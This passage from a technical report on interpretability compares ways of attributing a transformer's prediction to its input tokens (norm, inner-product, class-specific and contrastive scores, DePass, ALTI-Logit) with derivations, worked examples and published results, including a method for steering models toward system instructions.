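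Distance and inner product are closely related. With squared Euclidean distance, a contribution's advantage over the origin is

‖y‖² − ‖y − c_j‖² = 2 (y · c_j) − ‖c_j‖²

which is twice the inner-product score minus the squared length. The subtraction penalizes a contribution that overshoots. If a token contributes 2y and the other tokens cancel half of it, the inner product is twice ‖y‖², but the distance measure is zero because 2y is as far from y as the origin is. In the worked example the values are 24 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C, which gives the same order as the inner product.

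The ALTI formula itself is stricter, giving token A 100% and B and C nothing. It sets a token's score to zero when its Manhattan distance from y = (5, 1) reaches 6, the sum of y's entries. A is at a distance of 2, while B and C are both at 6. Because of this cutoff, the formula also can't show that a token opposed the output. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer and so can't explain individual classes. A later variant, ALTI-Logit, addresses this by working with logits.

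### A total that may be the same for every text

The inner-product score divides up the squared length of y, and this length is not a prediction. In a model that ends with a LayerNorm, it may not even depend on the text. Let x be the vector that enters the final LayerNorm, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let u = (x − μ)/σ. By definition, σ² is the average of (x_i − μ)² over the D dimensions, so

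‖u‖² = Σ_i (x_i − μ)² / σ² = Dσ² / σ² = D

If the learned factors, or gains, all equal g and the learned offset is zero, then y = gu and ‖y‖² = g²D for every input. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, which lowers the result slightly.) With D = 768 and g = 1, the total is 768 for an enthusiastic review, a lukewarm one and a string of random characters. RMSNorm gives the same result.

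If we add an RMSNorm with gains of 1 to the end of the worked example, the frozen map divides every contribution by √13, the root mean square of (5, 1). This divides every score by 13. The scores become 1.54, 0.15 and 0.31, which add up to 2, as they would for any other output.

Normalization gives y the same length for every text, so no edit to the text can change the total score, and a high score can't mean that the token made ‖y‖ larger. In the frozen map, the length appears to depend on the tokens only because the map holds the normalization scale fixed. The real model would recompute the scale and restore the length. The ranking of tokens within a text is still valid, because the score still compares the directions of the contributions with the direction of y.

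With unequal gains, the length varies from text to text. The squared length before the offset is Σ_i γ_i² u_i², where γ_i is the gain of dimension i and u_i is the normalized vector's component in that dimension. The length is greater when more of the normalized vector lies in dimensions with large gains. In two dimensions with gains of 2 and 1, for example, a normalized vector proportional to (5, 1) has a squared length of 7.77 after the gains, while one proportional to (1, 5) has 2.23. An offset adds a constant vector, which belongs to the bias term.

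Doubling y doubles every logit, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged but makes the softmax probabilities more extreme. Some researchers treat the length of y as a measure of the model's confidence. When the length is nearly constant, though, differences in confidence between texts must come from the direction of y.

### Hidden dimensions with extreme values

The inner product multiplies each entry of a token's contribution by the corresponding entry of y and sums the results. Suppose y has one entry of 30 and a hundred entries of 1. A token that adds 1 to the large entry scores 30, while a token that adds 0.25 to each of the others scores 25, even though its contribution is two and a half times as long.

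Trained models have had dimensions like this for years. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite*, took hidden states for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each dimension adds to the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the two lengths, so it splits into dimensions in the same way. In the last layer of each of the four models they studied, all with 768 dimensions, a few dimensions supplied most of the total:

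| Model | Largest dimension | Three largest together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| RoBERTa | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet | 97.3% | 97.8% |

In XLNet's last layer, the largest dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. By these figures, the largest dimension accounts for about 99% of ‖y‖². An inner-product score for XLNet would therefore depend almost entirely on each token's contribution to that one dimension out of 768, unless those contributions were tiny.

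Timkey and van Schijndel then set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. A dimension can have this little effect if its entry is nearly the same in every unembedding vector, because it then shifts all the logits by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities. The size of a hidden entry therefore doesn't show its effect on predictions unless we also know the unembedding entries that multiply it. Multiplying a hidden entry by some factor and dividing its unembedding entries by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged.

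The norm has the same weakness. Timkey and van Schijndel found that Euclidean distances between hidden states also depended on very few dimensions, and on essentially one in XLNet's last layer. They corrected for this by subtracting each dimension's average over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities between words then matched human judgments better in almost all layers. A similar correction might help the inner-product score, but Atad and colleagues do not report one.

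Extreme values, which researchers call massive activations, remain common in current models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 open models had entries above 100 that were also more than 1,000 times the median entry of the same vector. The largest value in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was 696,320, while the largest values in the Qwen3.5 models were in the hundreds to low thousands. Model size alone did not explain these differences. Two models that route each token through a few of many feed-forward networks had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size from the same families.

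These maxima cover all layers, and in 22 of the 24 models the largest value occurred in a hidden state between layers, not in the normalized output. Whether such a value affects y depends partly on its token position. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as concentrated at a single token position and largely the same for every input. A model that generates text takes y from the last position, so an extreme value at the first position would not be an entry of y. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in every token's representation in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. If one entry is still far larger than all the others at the final normalization, it will account for nearly all of the normalized vector's fixed length unless its gain is small.

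*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) provides more direct evidence about y by examining the last layer of many modern language models. It finds outlier dimensions there too, and most of those in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model are not outliers in earlier layers. Unlike the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet, the last-layer outliers clearly affect predictions. Together with the unembedding vectors, they favour frequent words. When a rarer word fits the context better, the other dimensions have to outweigh them.

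This can be a problem for the inner-product score. Suppose a model correctly predicts a rare word, but the largest entries of y still favour words like "the". A token that reinforced those entries could then score higher than the token that made the model choose the rare word. Atad and colleagues do not report how much of their scores comes from the largest dimensions. One could leave those dimensions out and see whether the ranking changes.

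### What a negative score means

A negative inner-product score means only that the contribution makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with y. A token with a negative score can still support the model's prediction. Suppose two tokens contribute (6, −1) and (−1, 2), so that the output is again (5, 1), and the unembedding vectors are still w_1 = (1, 1) and w_2 = (1, −1). Their scores are 29 and −3, but the second token adds 1 to the logit of class 1, the predicted class, and subtracts 3 from the logit of class 2. Without its vector, the logits would be 5 and 7, and the model would predict class 2.

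To see how this happens, write each contribution as c_j = s_j y + r_j, where s_j is the token's share (y · c_j)/‖y‖² and r_j is at a right angle to y. The token's part of the logit of class k is then

w_k · c_j = s_j (w_k · y) + w_k · r_j

The inner-product score keeps s_j and discards r_j, so it assigns the token the same fraction of every class's logit. For the second token this fraction is −3/26, or about −12%, which would lower both logits by similar amounts. The token actually raises one logit and lowers the other because of r_j. The r_j sum to zero over all tokens, but a single token's r_j can affect the choice of class more than its part along y does.

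A positive score does not reliably indicate support either. In the original worked example, the inner product ranks token A first, C second and B last. Token A has no effect on the choice of class, and token C adds 2 to the logit of class 2 and nothing to that of class 1. Only token B favours the class the model predicts.

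## Scoring a token by its contribution to one class

Someone who asks why a model labelled a review as positive, or why it wrote "Paris", has a particular output in mind. A contribution's length and its agreement with y are the same whichever output that is. The class-specific score depends on it. For class k, the score of token j is

w_k · c_j = w_kᵀ T_j x_j

where w_k is the unembedding vector of class k. This is the inner-product score with w_k in place of y, and the result is a number of logits. If a token scores 2, its contribution adds 2 to the logit of class k, and if it scores −2, its contribution subtracts 2. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so raising one class's logit by 2 and leaving the others alone multiplies its odds against each other class by e², or about 7.4.

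To find the total, replace y in the logit with the sum of its parts:

w_k · y = Σ_j w_k · c_j + w_k · b

The scores of all tokens add up to the logit of class k minus the bias term's contribution. If the classifier adds its own constant to each logit, that constant is subtracted too. Atad and colleagues give the same total but leave out the bias term. The sum of the scores is easier to interpret than the squared length of y, because the model computes its probabilities directly from the logits.

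As with the inner-product score, one backward pass through the patched model is enough to score every token, but it starts from w_k instead of y. The method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) similarly sends the target's unembedding vector backward through the layers, then takes the inner product of each token's embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. Unlike the frozen linear map, it passes some of the credit through the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, and it takes a weighted average of the two ways to freeze a gated neuron. Its scores also no longer add up exactly to the logit, because it approximates the attention softmax.

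### From model components to input tokens

The practice of measuring parts of a transformer in logits is called direct logit attribution, and later researchers usually credit it to Elhage and colleagues. Normalization aside, the residual connections make the final hidden state a sum of the embedding and the block outputs, so the inner product of w_k with each of these vectors shows how much it adds to the logit of class k. An attention block's part splits further, because each head's output is a weighted sum over positions. Position j's part, through one head, is

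a_ij w_k · (W x_j)

where x_j is now the hidden state that enters the layer at position j.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out fully for a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward block. Its logits are the sum of a direct path and one term per head. The direct path runs from the current token's embedding straight to the unembedding, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head's term shows how much attending to an earlier token changes the logit of each possible next token. In this model x_j is the embedding of token j, so a position's part of the logit is also the token's part.

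With more layers, a position's contribution can differ from that of its input token, because the hidden state there already contains information from other tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of dealing with this. The first treats each hidden state as if it still belonged to the token at its position, and adds up that position's contributions over all layers. The second, ALTI-Logit, divides each position's contribution among the input tokens using the shares that ALTI calculates from distances. In the paper's illustration, the model is about to predict "time", and the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The token "upon" accounts for half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

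This calculation assumes that each token in a hidden state contributes to the predicted word's logit in proportion to its share. Suppose the hidden state that adds 10 logits is the sum of two vectors, one adding 14 and the other subtracting 4. If ALTI gives each a share of one half, ALTI-Logit assigns 5 logits to each, even though the second lowers the logit. The scores also divide among tokens only what the attention blocks add directly to the logit, not what the feed-forward blocks add directly.

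Carrying whole vectors to the last layer and taking the inner product with w_k only there avoids both problems. It also counts indirect effects, because the token block T_j includes every path from token j to the output that remains after freezing. Jantsch and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through later layers, which makes it less informative about early layers.

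### How DePass works

In October 2025, Hong and colleagues published DePass, which computes class-specific scores by carrying the tokens' vectors forward. DePass first runs the model normally and records the attention weights, the normalization scales and the activation of every neuron. It then repeats the run with each hidden state split into N vectors, one for each input token.

At the embedding layer, the hidden state at position 3 splits into the embedding of token 3 and N − 1 zero vectors. Normalization and attention then process each token's vectors separately, using the recorded values. If position 5 attends to position 3, the vector for token 3 at position 5 becomes nonzero. The residual connection adds the results to the existing vectors.

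DePass agrees with the frozen linear map until the feed-forward block, where it uses the softmax rule described earlier. For each neuron, DePass calculates how much each of the N token vectors adds to the neuron's input, applies softmax to the N results, and divides the neuron's output among the tokens in those proportions. After the last layer, each token's score is the inner product of w_k with that token's vector. The scores add up to the logit because every step preserved the sum.

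Softmax gives a token a share of a neuron's output even if the token supplies nothing to it, because e⁰ is 1. Suppose one token in a prompt of 100 supplies 2 to a neuron and the other 99 supply zero. That token receives e²/(e² + 99), about 7% of the output, and the other 99 share the remaining 93%. If it had supplied 10, its share would have been 99.6%. The ratio rule would give that token all of the output in both cases.

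The rule also makes a word's score depend on how finely we divide it. For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", Hong and colleagues report scores of 6.16 for the fragment "Catal" and 1.27 for "onia", which add up to 7.43. When they represent the whole word as a single vector from the start, it scores 6.38, and the scores of the following words rise so that the total stays the same. Under the ratio rule, the fragments' scores would add up exactly to the word's score.

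Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic and defend it with experiments on Llama 2 7B, using Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". They compared it with a linear rule that, from their description, matches the ratio rule. In the first test, they removed the top-scored 10% of tokens, so a larger change in the probability of the correct answer is better. The average change was 80.8% with the softmax rule and 59.4% with the linear rule. In the second, they kept only the top half of the tokens, so a smaller change is better. The change was 81.6% with the softmax rule and 92.3% with the linear rule. This is the most direct evidence so far for preferring one feed-forward rule to another, though it comes from one model and short prompts.

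### Testing DePass

Any direction in the hidden space can replace the class vector w_k. Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading words in a prompt. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to hidden states, to tell truthful contexts from untruthful ones. Then they gave a model a false statement followed by a question about the same fact, scored the tokens with the probe's weight vector, and masked those that contributed most to an "untruthful" classification.

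For comparison they used TACS, an earlier method that masks the tokens whose own hidden states the probe classifies as untruthful. Both methods masked the same number of tokens. On CounterFact, a set of questions with plausible false answers, the percentages of correct answers included:

| Model | Question only | With a false statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
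| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |

DePass did better than TACS on all six models with these questions, probably because the hidden state that reveals a false claim often sits at a later position than the word that introduced it, so masking at the revealing position removes the wrong word. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DePass did better than TACS on the four Llama models but worse on both Qwen2 models. The experiment has no condition with randomly masked tokens, so it's hard to tell how much of the recovery comes from finding the right words and how much from making the false statement unreadable.

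Jantsch and colleagues independently tested DePass on Llama 3.1 8B and got much weaker results. They replaced token embeddings with zeros and measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained, once keeping only the top-scored tokens and once removing only those tokens. The difference between the two measurements, averaged over different numbers of tokens, should be large if the top-scored tokens are the ones that matter.

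| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention weights beat DePass on all three tasks. DePass's figure on film reviews is negative, meaning that removing its top-scored tokens preserved the prediction better than keeping only those tokens. Jantsch and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they masked tokens differently from Hong and colleagues, who deleted them and joined the rest. Those differences could explain a moderate gap but hardly a result below random. The softmax rule may be part of the cause, because the share it gives to uninvolved tokens grows with the length of the text. Testing the ratio rule on the same reviews would show whether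 it is.

### Comparing two instructions by their share of a logit

Scores in logits are easy to add up over a stretch of text, and the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) depends on this. The paper studies prompts in which two instructions conflict. For example, the operator's system message might ask for answers in English while the user asks for French. Models should give priority to the system message, but they often follow the user.

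Their method, V-Steer, runs the model on the prompt and takes the token it is most likely to produce first, such as "Je". For each head in each layer, V-Steer adds up the direct contributions to that token's logit from all positions in the system instruction, and does the same for the user's instruction. If the user's total exceeds the system's by more than a set margin, V-Steer multiplies the vectors that the head reads from the system instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its answer with the edited vectors.

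On one set of conflicting prompts, editing the heads selected by attribution raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that obeyed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Attribution explains little of that rise, because editing every head gave 83.9%. The advantage of selecting heads is fewer side effects, as answers degenerated into repetition 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.29% when every head was edited. Zeng and colleagues also found that selecting heads by logit share did at least as well as selecting them at random or by gradients.

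The same totals help explain why stronger wording fails. On a related set of prompts, adding a sentence that told the model it must always follow the constraint raised obedience only from 6.6% to 10.8%. It barely changed the pattern of heads in which the user's instruction dominated.

These totals are calculated for positions rather than input tokens. The user's message comes after the system message, so by the middle layers its hidden states may already contain information from the system instruction, which V-Steer counts as part of the user's contribution. Zeng's earlier paper *Who is In Charge?* (2025) used the same kind of split to look for signs that a model detects a conflict. In 25.61% of the conflicts between system and user, one instruction raised the logit of the first token while the other lowered it. In the rest, both instructions moved that logit in the same direction, which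 leaves open how they affected the logits of the alternatives.

### Adding a second class

The worked example shows why the alternatives matter. With w_1 = (1, 1) and w_2 = (1, −1), the class-specific scores are:

| Token | Contribution c_j | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Total | (5, 1) | 6 | 4 |

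The totals are the two logits. Token A has the highest score for each class, but as we have seen, it doesn't affect the choice between the classes. If we looked only at the scores for class 1, the class the model predicts, A would appear to be the main reason for the prediction.

Atad and colleagues illustrate the purpose of class-specific attribution with the question of why a model predicted "cat" over "dog". But their formula contains only one unembedding vector, so it can't compare the two classes. It shows which tokens raised the logit of "cat", but not whether the same tokens raised the logit of "dog" just as much.

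The contrastive score answers it by subtracting one class-specific score from the other. For a target class k and an alternative m, called the foil, the score of token j is

w_k · c_j − w_m · c_j = (w_k − w_m) · c_j

A contrastive score takes no more computation than a class-specific score, because the backward pass can start from w_k − w_m. The contrastive scores add up to the difference between the two logits, apart from the bias term. That difference is the log odds of class k against class m, so each token's score measures how far it shifts those odds. A change that affects every logit equally, such as adding the same vector to every unembedding vector, changes the class-specific scores but not the contrastive ones.

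For class 1 against class 2, we can check the scores by subtracting each contribution from y and recomputing the probability of class 1, which starts at 0.881:

| Token | Contrastive score | Logits without the token's vector | Probability of class 1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.881 |
| B | 4 | 4 and 6 | 0.119 |
| C | −2 | 6 and 2 | 0.982 |

Removing A changes nothing, removing B reverses the prediction, and removing C makes the model more confident. The contrastive scores match each of these effects in direction and size. The match is exact because the check leaves the other contributions unchanged, whereas deleting a word from the text would change them too.

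Yin and Neubig applied this kind of question to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). In their example, a model predicts "barking", and the words that explain why it chose "barking" instead of "crying" can differ from those that explain why it chose "barking" instead of "walking". They observed that scores for a single target usually favour the token just before the prediction, plausibly because this token limits the choice to words of the right grammatical kind, which helps "crying" and "walking" as much as "barking".

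They applied the idea to gradients and to deleting tokens. Ferrando and colleagues then applied it to logit shares, for example to explain why GPT-2 predicts "has" rather than "have" when the subject of the sentence is "report". This report later discusses how well such scores find the words that determine the correct grammatical form.

Scores that Hong and colleagues printed for a real prompt show the same effect as the worked example. For "The capital of France is", they listed DePass scores for two possible next words, "Paris" and "known". Subtracting one list from the other gives contrastive scores:

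| Token | Score for "Paris" | Score for "known" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

The word "capital" scores highest by far in both lists because it makes both continuations more likely. "France" overtakes it when we score words by how much they favor "Paris" over "known". The logit for "Paris" is 4.50 higher than the logit for "known", which makes "Paris" about 90 times as likely. Subtracting the contribution of "France" would reduce that to about 3.5 times. This is a single prompt that the researchers chose as an illustration, but it shows that the choice of score can change the top-ranked word in a trained model.

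### Choosing the target and the foil

Naming a class is easy when a classifier has only two, because the foil is the one the model didn't predict. Llama 3 chooses among roughly 128,000 tokens, any of which could be the foil.

The ranking can depend heavily on that decision. If we add a third class to the worked example, with unembedding vector w_3 = (0, 3), its logit is 3, so the model still predicts class 1.

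| Token | Class 1 against class 2 | Class 1 against class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | −4 |
| C | −2 | 3 |

Token B is the main reason class 1 beats class 2, but it also does more than any other token to help class 3 against class 1. Token A has no effect on the comparison with class 2 but ranks first in the comparison with class 3. Both columns are correct, but neither can be inferred from the other or from a score for class 1 alone.

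The second most likely token is a natural foil, but it may be a trivial variant of the target, such as the same word with a capital letter. The scores would then explain the spelling. Another possibility is to compare the target with all classes at once, weighting each by its probability p_m:

(w_k − Σ_m p_m w_m) · c_j

The vector in brackets is the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to y, so the score estimates how much the token's contribution raises that log-probability. The estimate is accurate only for small contributions. The score also combines the comparisons with all other classes into one number, so a token that raises the target relative to one class and lowers it relative to another may score near zero.

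An answer of 200 tokens has 200 targets, each with its own foil, output position and frozen linear map. One can add up a prompt token's class-specific scores over the whole answer, since they are all in logits. But the sum of the logits is not the log-probability of the answer, because each token's probability also depends on the other logits at its position. From the second token on, the input also includes the answer so far. If a model writes "New York", the token "New" may get much of the credit for "York", which does little to explain what in the prompt led to that city.

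Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the first token. This works best when the instructions conflict from the first word, as when one asks for English and the other for French. If the model begins with a token that fits either instruction, such as "Sure", the two instructions' shares of that token's logit don't show which one the rest of the answer will follow.

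## Which formal properties separate the three scores

In the worked example, token A ranks first by norm, by inner product and by its class-specific score for class 1, but its contrastive score is zero. We can't tell from one example which score to trust, so this table compares how each score behaves for every model and text. The table's totals leave out bias terms. The last two columns cover changes to a model's weights that don't change any of its predicted probabilities.

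| Score | Total over all tokens | Has a sign | Needs a target | Rescaling the hidden dimensions | Adding one vector to every unembedding vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of c_j | Nothing the model computes | No | No | Changes the score | No effect |
| Norm of T_j | Nothing the model computes | No | No | Changes the score | No effect |
| Inner product | Squared length of y | Yes | No | Changes the score | No effect |
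| Class-specific | Logit of class k | Yes | One class | No effect | Changes the score |
| Contrastive | Difference between two logits | Yes | Two classes | No effect | No effect |

If two sets of weights give the same probabilities for every text, a score that explains predictions should rank the tokens in the same way for both. Otherwise the ranking partly reflects how the model happens to store its numbers. Only the contrastive score passes both tests. It is also the only score whose total, the log odds of one class against another, we could calculate from the output probabilities alone.

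### Derivation: rescaling the hidden dimensions

Choose any nonzero number s_i for each hidden dimension i. Multiply the final normalization's gain and offset for that dimension by s_i, and divide entry i of every unembedding vector by s_i. (If the model uses one matrix for both embeddings and unembeddings, we first have to store them separately.)

Let S be the diagonal matrix with the numbers s_i on its diagonal. The output vector becomes Sy, the unembedding vector of class k becomes S⁻¹w_k, and the logit is

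(S⁻¹w_k) · (Sy) = w_k · y

as before. This holds for every class and every input, so no prediction changes.

In the frozen linear map, only the last step is different. The token block T_j becomes ST_j and the contribution vector c_j becomes Sc_j. The class-specific score is then (S⁻¹w_k) · (Sc_j) = w_k · c_j, the same as before, and so is the contrastive score. But the norm becomes ‖Sc_j‖, and the inner-product score becomes

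(Sy) · (Sc_j) = Σ_i s_i² y_i c_ji

where y_i and c_ji are the entries of the original vectors. Each dimension now counts with weight s_i², which we are free to choose.

In the worked example, we can multiply either of the two dimensions by 10:

| Score | Weights | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of c_j | Original | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Norm of c_j | Second dimension × 10 | 4 | 20 | 10.05 |
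| Norm of c_j | First dimension × 10 | 40 | 2 | 10.05 |
| Inner product | Original | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Inner product | Second dimension × 10 | 20 | 200 | −95 |
| Inner product | First dimension × 10 | 2,000 | 2 | 499 |
| Class 1 | All three versions | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Token B has the largest norm in one version of the model and the smallest in another. Token C's inner-product score changes sign, from 4 to −95. Multiplying the second dimension by 10 also changes the spectral norms of the token blocks to 10, 20 and 22.6, although their order happens to stay the same here.

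Researchers often make this kind of change for convenience. They "fold" the gain into the unembedding by multiplying each unembedding entry by the gain of its dimension and setting the gain to 1. Two people who compute norms for the same model can therefore get different rankings if only one of them folds. With all the gains set to 1, the inner-product scores also add up to the same total for every text, apart from the bias terms.

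We can also delete the final LayerNorm's offset β from the output vector y and add w_k · β to the logit of each class k as a constant. This affects only the inner-product score. The contributions c_j stay the same, but each token's score decreases by β · c_j because y no longer includes β. In the earlier example with a bias term of (−4, 3), the scores of A, B and C were 4, 8 and −3. If that bias term is the final LayerNorm's offset, moving it into class constants of −1 and −7 changes the scores to 20, 2 and 4.

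Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, removes the dependence on s_i. But this makes all dimensions equally important, whether or not the unembedding uses them.

The same problem affects other measurements inside transformers. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) criticize a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced to measure how strongly one attention head feeds another. The score divides the norm of a product of two weight matrices by the norms of the two matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged but changes the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose an alternative that depends only on the directions a head reads and writes, not on the sizes of its weights. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2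 small, the two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation even between closely related measures, but the highest-ranked pairs do often differ.

### Derivation: shifting every unembedding vector

Now leave the hidden dimensions alone and add the same vector v to every unembedding vector. The logit of class k becomes

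(w_k + v) · y = w_k · y + v · y

Adding the same vector v to every class's unembedding vector w_k adds the same term to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same. Norms and inner-product scores don't change because they don't involve the unembedding. The contrastive score also stays the same, since v cancels in (w_k + v) − (w_m + v). But the class-specific score gains v · c_j.

With v = (−1, 0), the unembedding vectors of the worked example become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the logits change from 6 and 4 to 1 and −1. The probability of class 1 is still 0.881.

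| Token | Class 1, original | Class 1, shifted | Class 1 against class 2, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Token A supplied two thirds of the logit in the original version and supplies none of it in the shifted one.

For a short text, we can change the class-specific scores for one class to any values we like without changing the model's predictions. If no contribution vector is a weighted sum of the others, we can find a vector v that gives v · c_j any chosen value for each token, then add v to every class's output weights. This is possible only when the text has no more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, and Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072. Each token's score shifts by the same amount for every class, so the differences between classes stay the same.

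The usual remedy is to centre the unembedding by subtracting the average unembedding vector from each one. The v in our example does exactly this, because the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0). Centring makes the result independent of v, and it also turns the class-specific score into a contrastive one:

w_k − (1/K) Σ_m w_m = (1/K) Σ_m (w_k − w_m)

where K is the number of classes. The centred score is therefore the average of the contrastive scores against all classes. With two classes, that is half the ordinary contrastive score, since comparing a class with itself gives zero. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, nearly all of the comparisons are with tokens the model would never choose. A score that weights each comparison by the probability of the other class, such as the gradient-based one described earlier, is also unaffected by v.

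### Which hidden directions matter to a prediction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, combine both changes in one formula. They allow any invertible matrix in place of S, including ones that mix dimensions, which a gain alone can't do. Training depends only on a language model's probabilities, so they conclude that it can't single out one version of the hidden space. We therefore have no obvious reason to expect ordinary lengths and angles in that space to mean anything. This argument is slightly too strong if training also penalizes large weights, because the penalty is smaller for some versions than for others, but the penalty doesn't make length match influence on predictions.

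According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), researchers have proved that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes this hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

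Park and colleagues propose a different inner product, which they derive from how concepts vary. Two concepts are "causally separable" if one can change without the other, as with the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that the value of one concept in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is independent of the value of the other. The formula they use for two differences between unembedding vectors, g and h, is

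gᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ h

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every vocabulary token counted equally. Their requirements still leave as many free numbers as there are hidden dimensions. They set all of these to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing.

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues reported appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. If so, finding them is weak evidence that this inner product captures meaning. The argument about lengths and angles doesn't depend on that evidence.

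For output vectors, the matching inner product uses Cov(w) itself instead of its inverse. This suggests a variant of the inner-product score, which is a further derivation and not something Park and colleagues propose:

yᵀ Cov(w) c_j

Neither of the two changes to the weights affects this score. Rescaling turns Cov(w) into S⁻¹ Cov(w) S⁻¹, which cancels the S in Sy and Sc_j. Adding v to every vector doesn't change the covariance. The scores add up to the variance of the logits over the vocabulary, apart from the bias term, and they don't require a chosen target. In the worked example, Cov(w) has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, so tokens A, B and C score 0, 2 and −1. With two classes, these scores are always proportional to the contrastive scores.

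With a large vocabulary, the variant has the same weakness as the centred class-specific score, because it counts every token equally. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured how much this can matter.

Xu folded the gain into the unembedding, centred it, and computed its singular directions. These are perpendicular directions in the hidden space, ordered by how far a step of fixed length along each one moves the logits. Xu divided them into twenty equal bands and studied the 5% that move the logits least. The experiment covered ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in this bottom band with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length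 in random directions.

Logit distance is the squared length of the change in the centred logits, so it gives every pair of vocabulary tokens equal weight. Up to a constant, it is the squared length of a hidden-state change under the inner product of Park and colleagues. Prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. For small changes, it weights each pair of tokens by the product of their probabilities. If a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of about one half each, raising one logit slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction noticeably. Making the same change to the logits of two improbable tokens produces the same logit distance but almost no prediction change.

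In all ten models, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did but changed the prediction several times as much on average (3.5 times in Qwen3 8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3 1.7B). Depending on the model, they replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. Per unit of logit distance, they affected the prediction about 12 to 38 times as much as random changes did.

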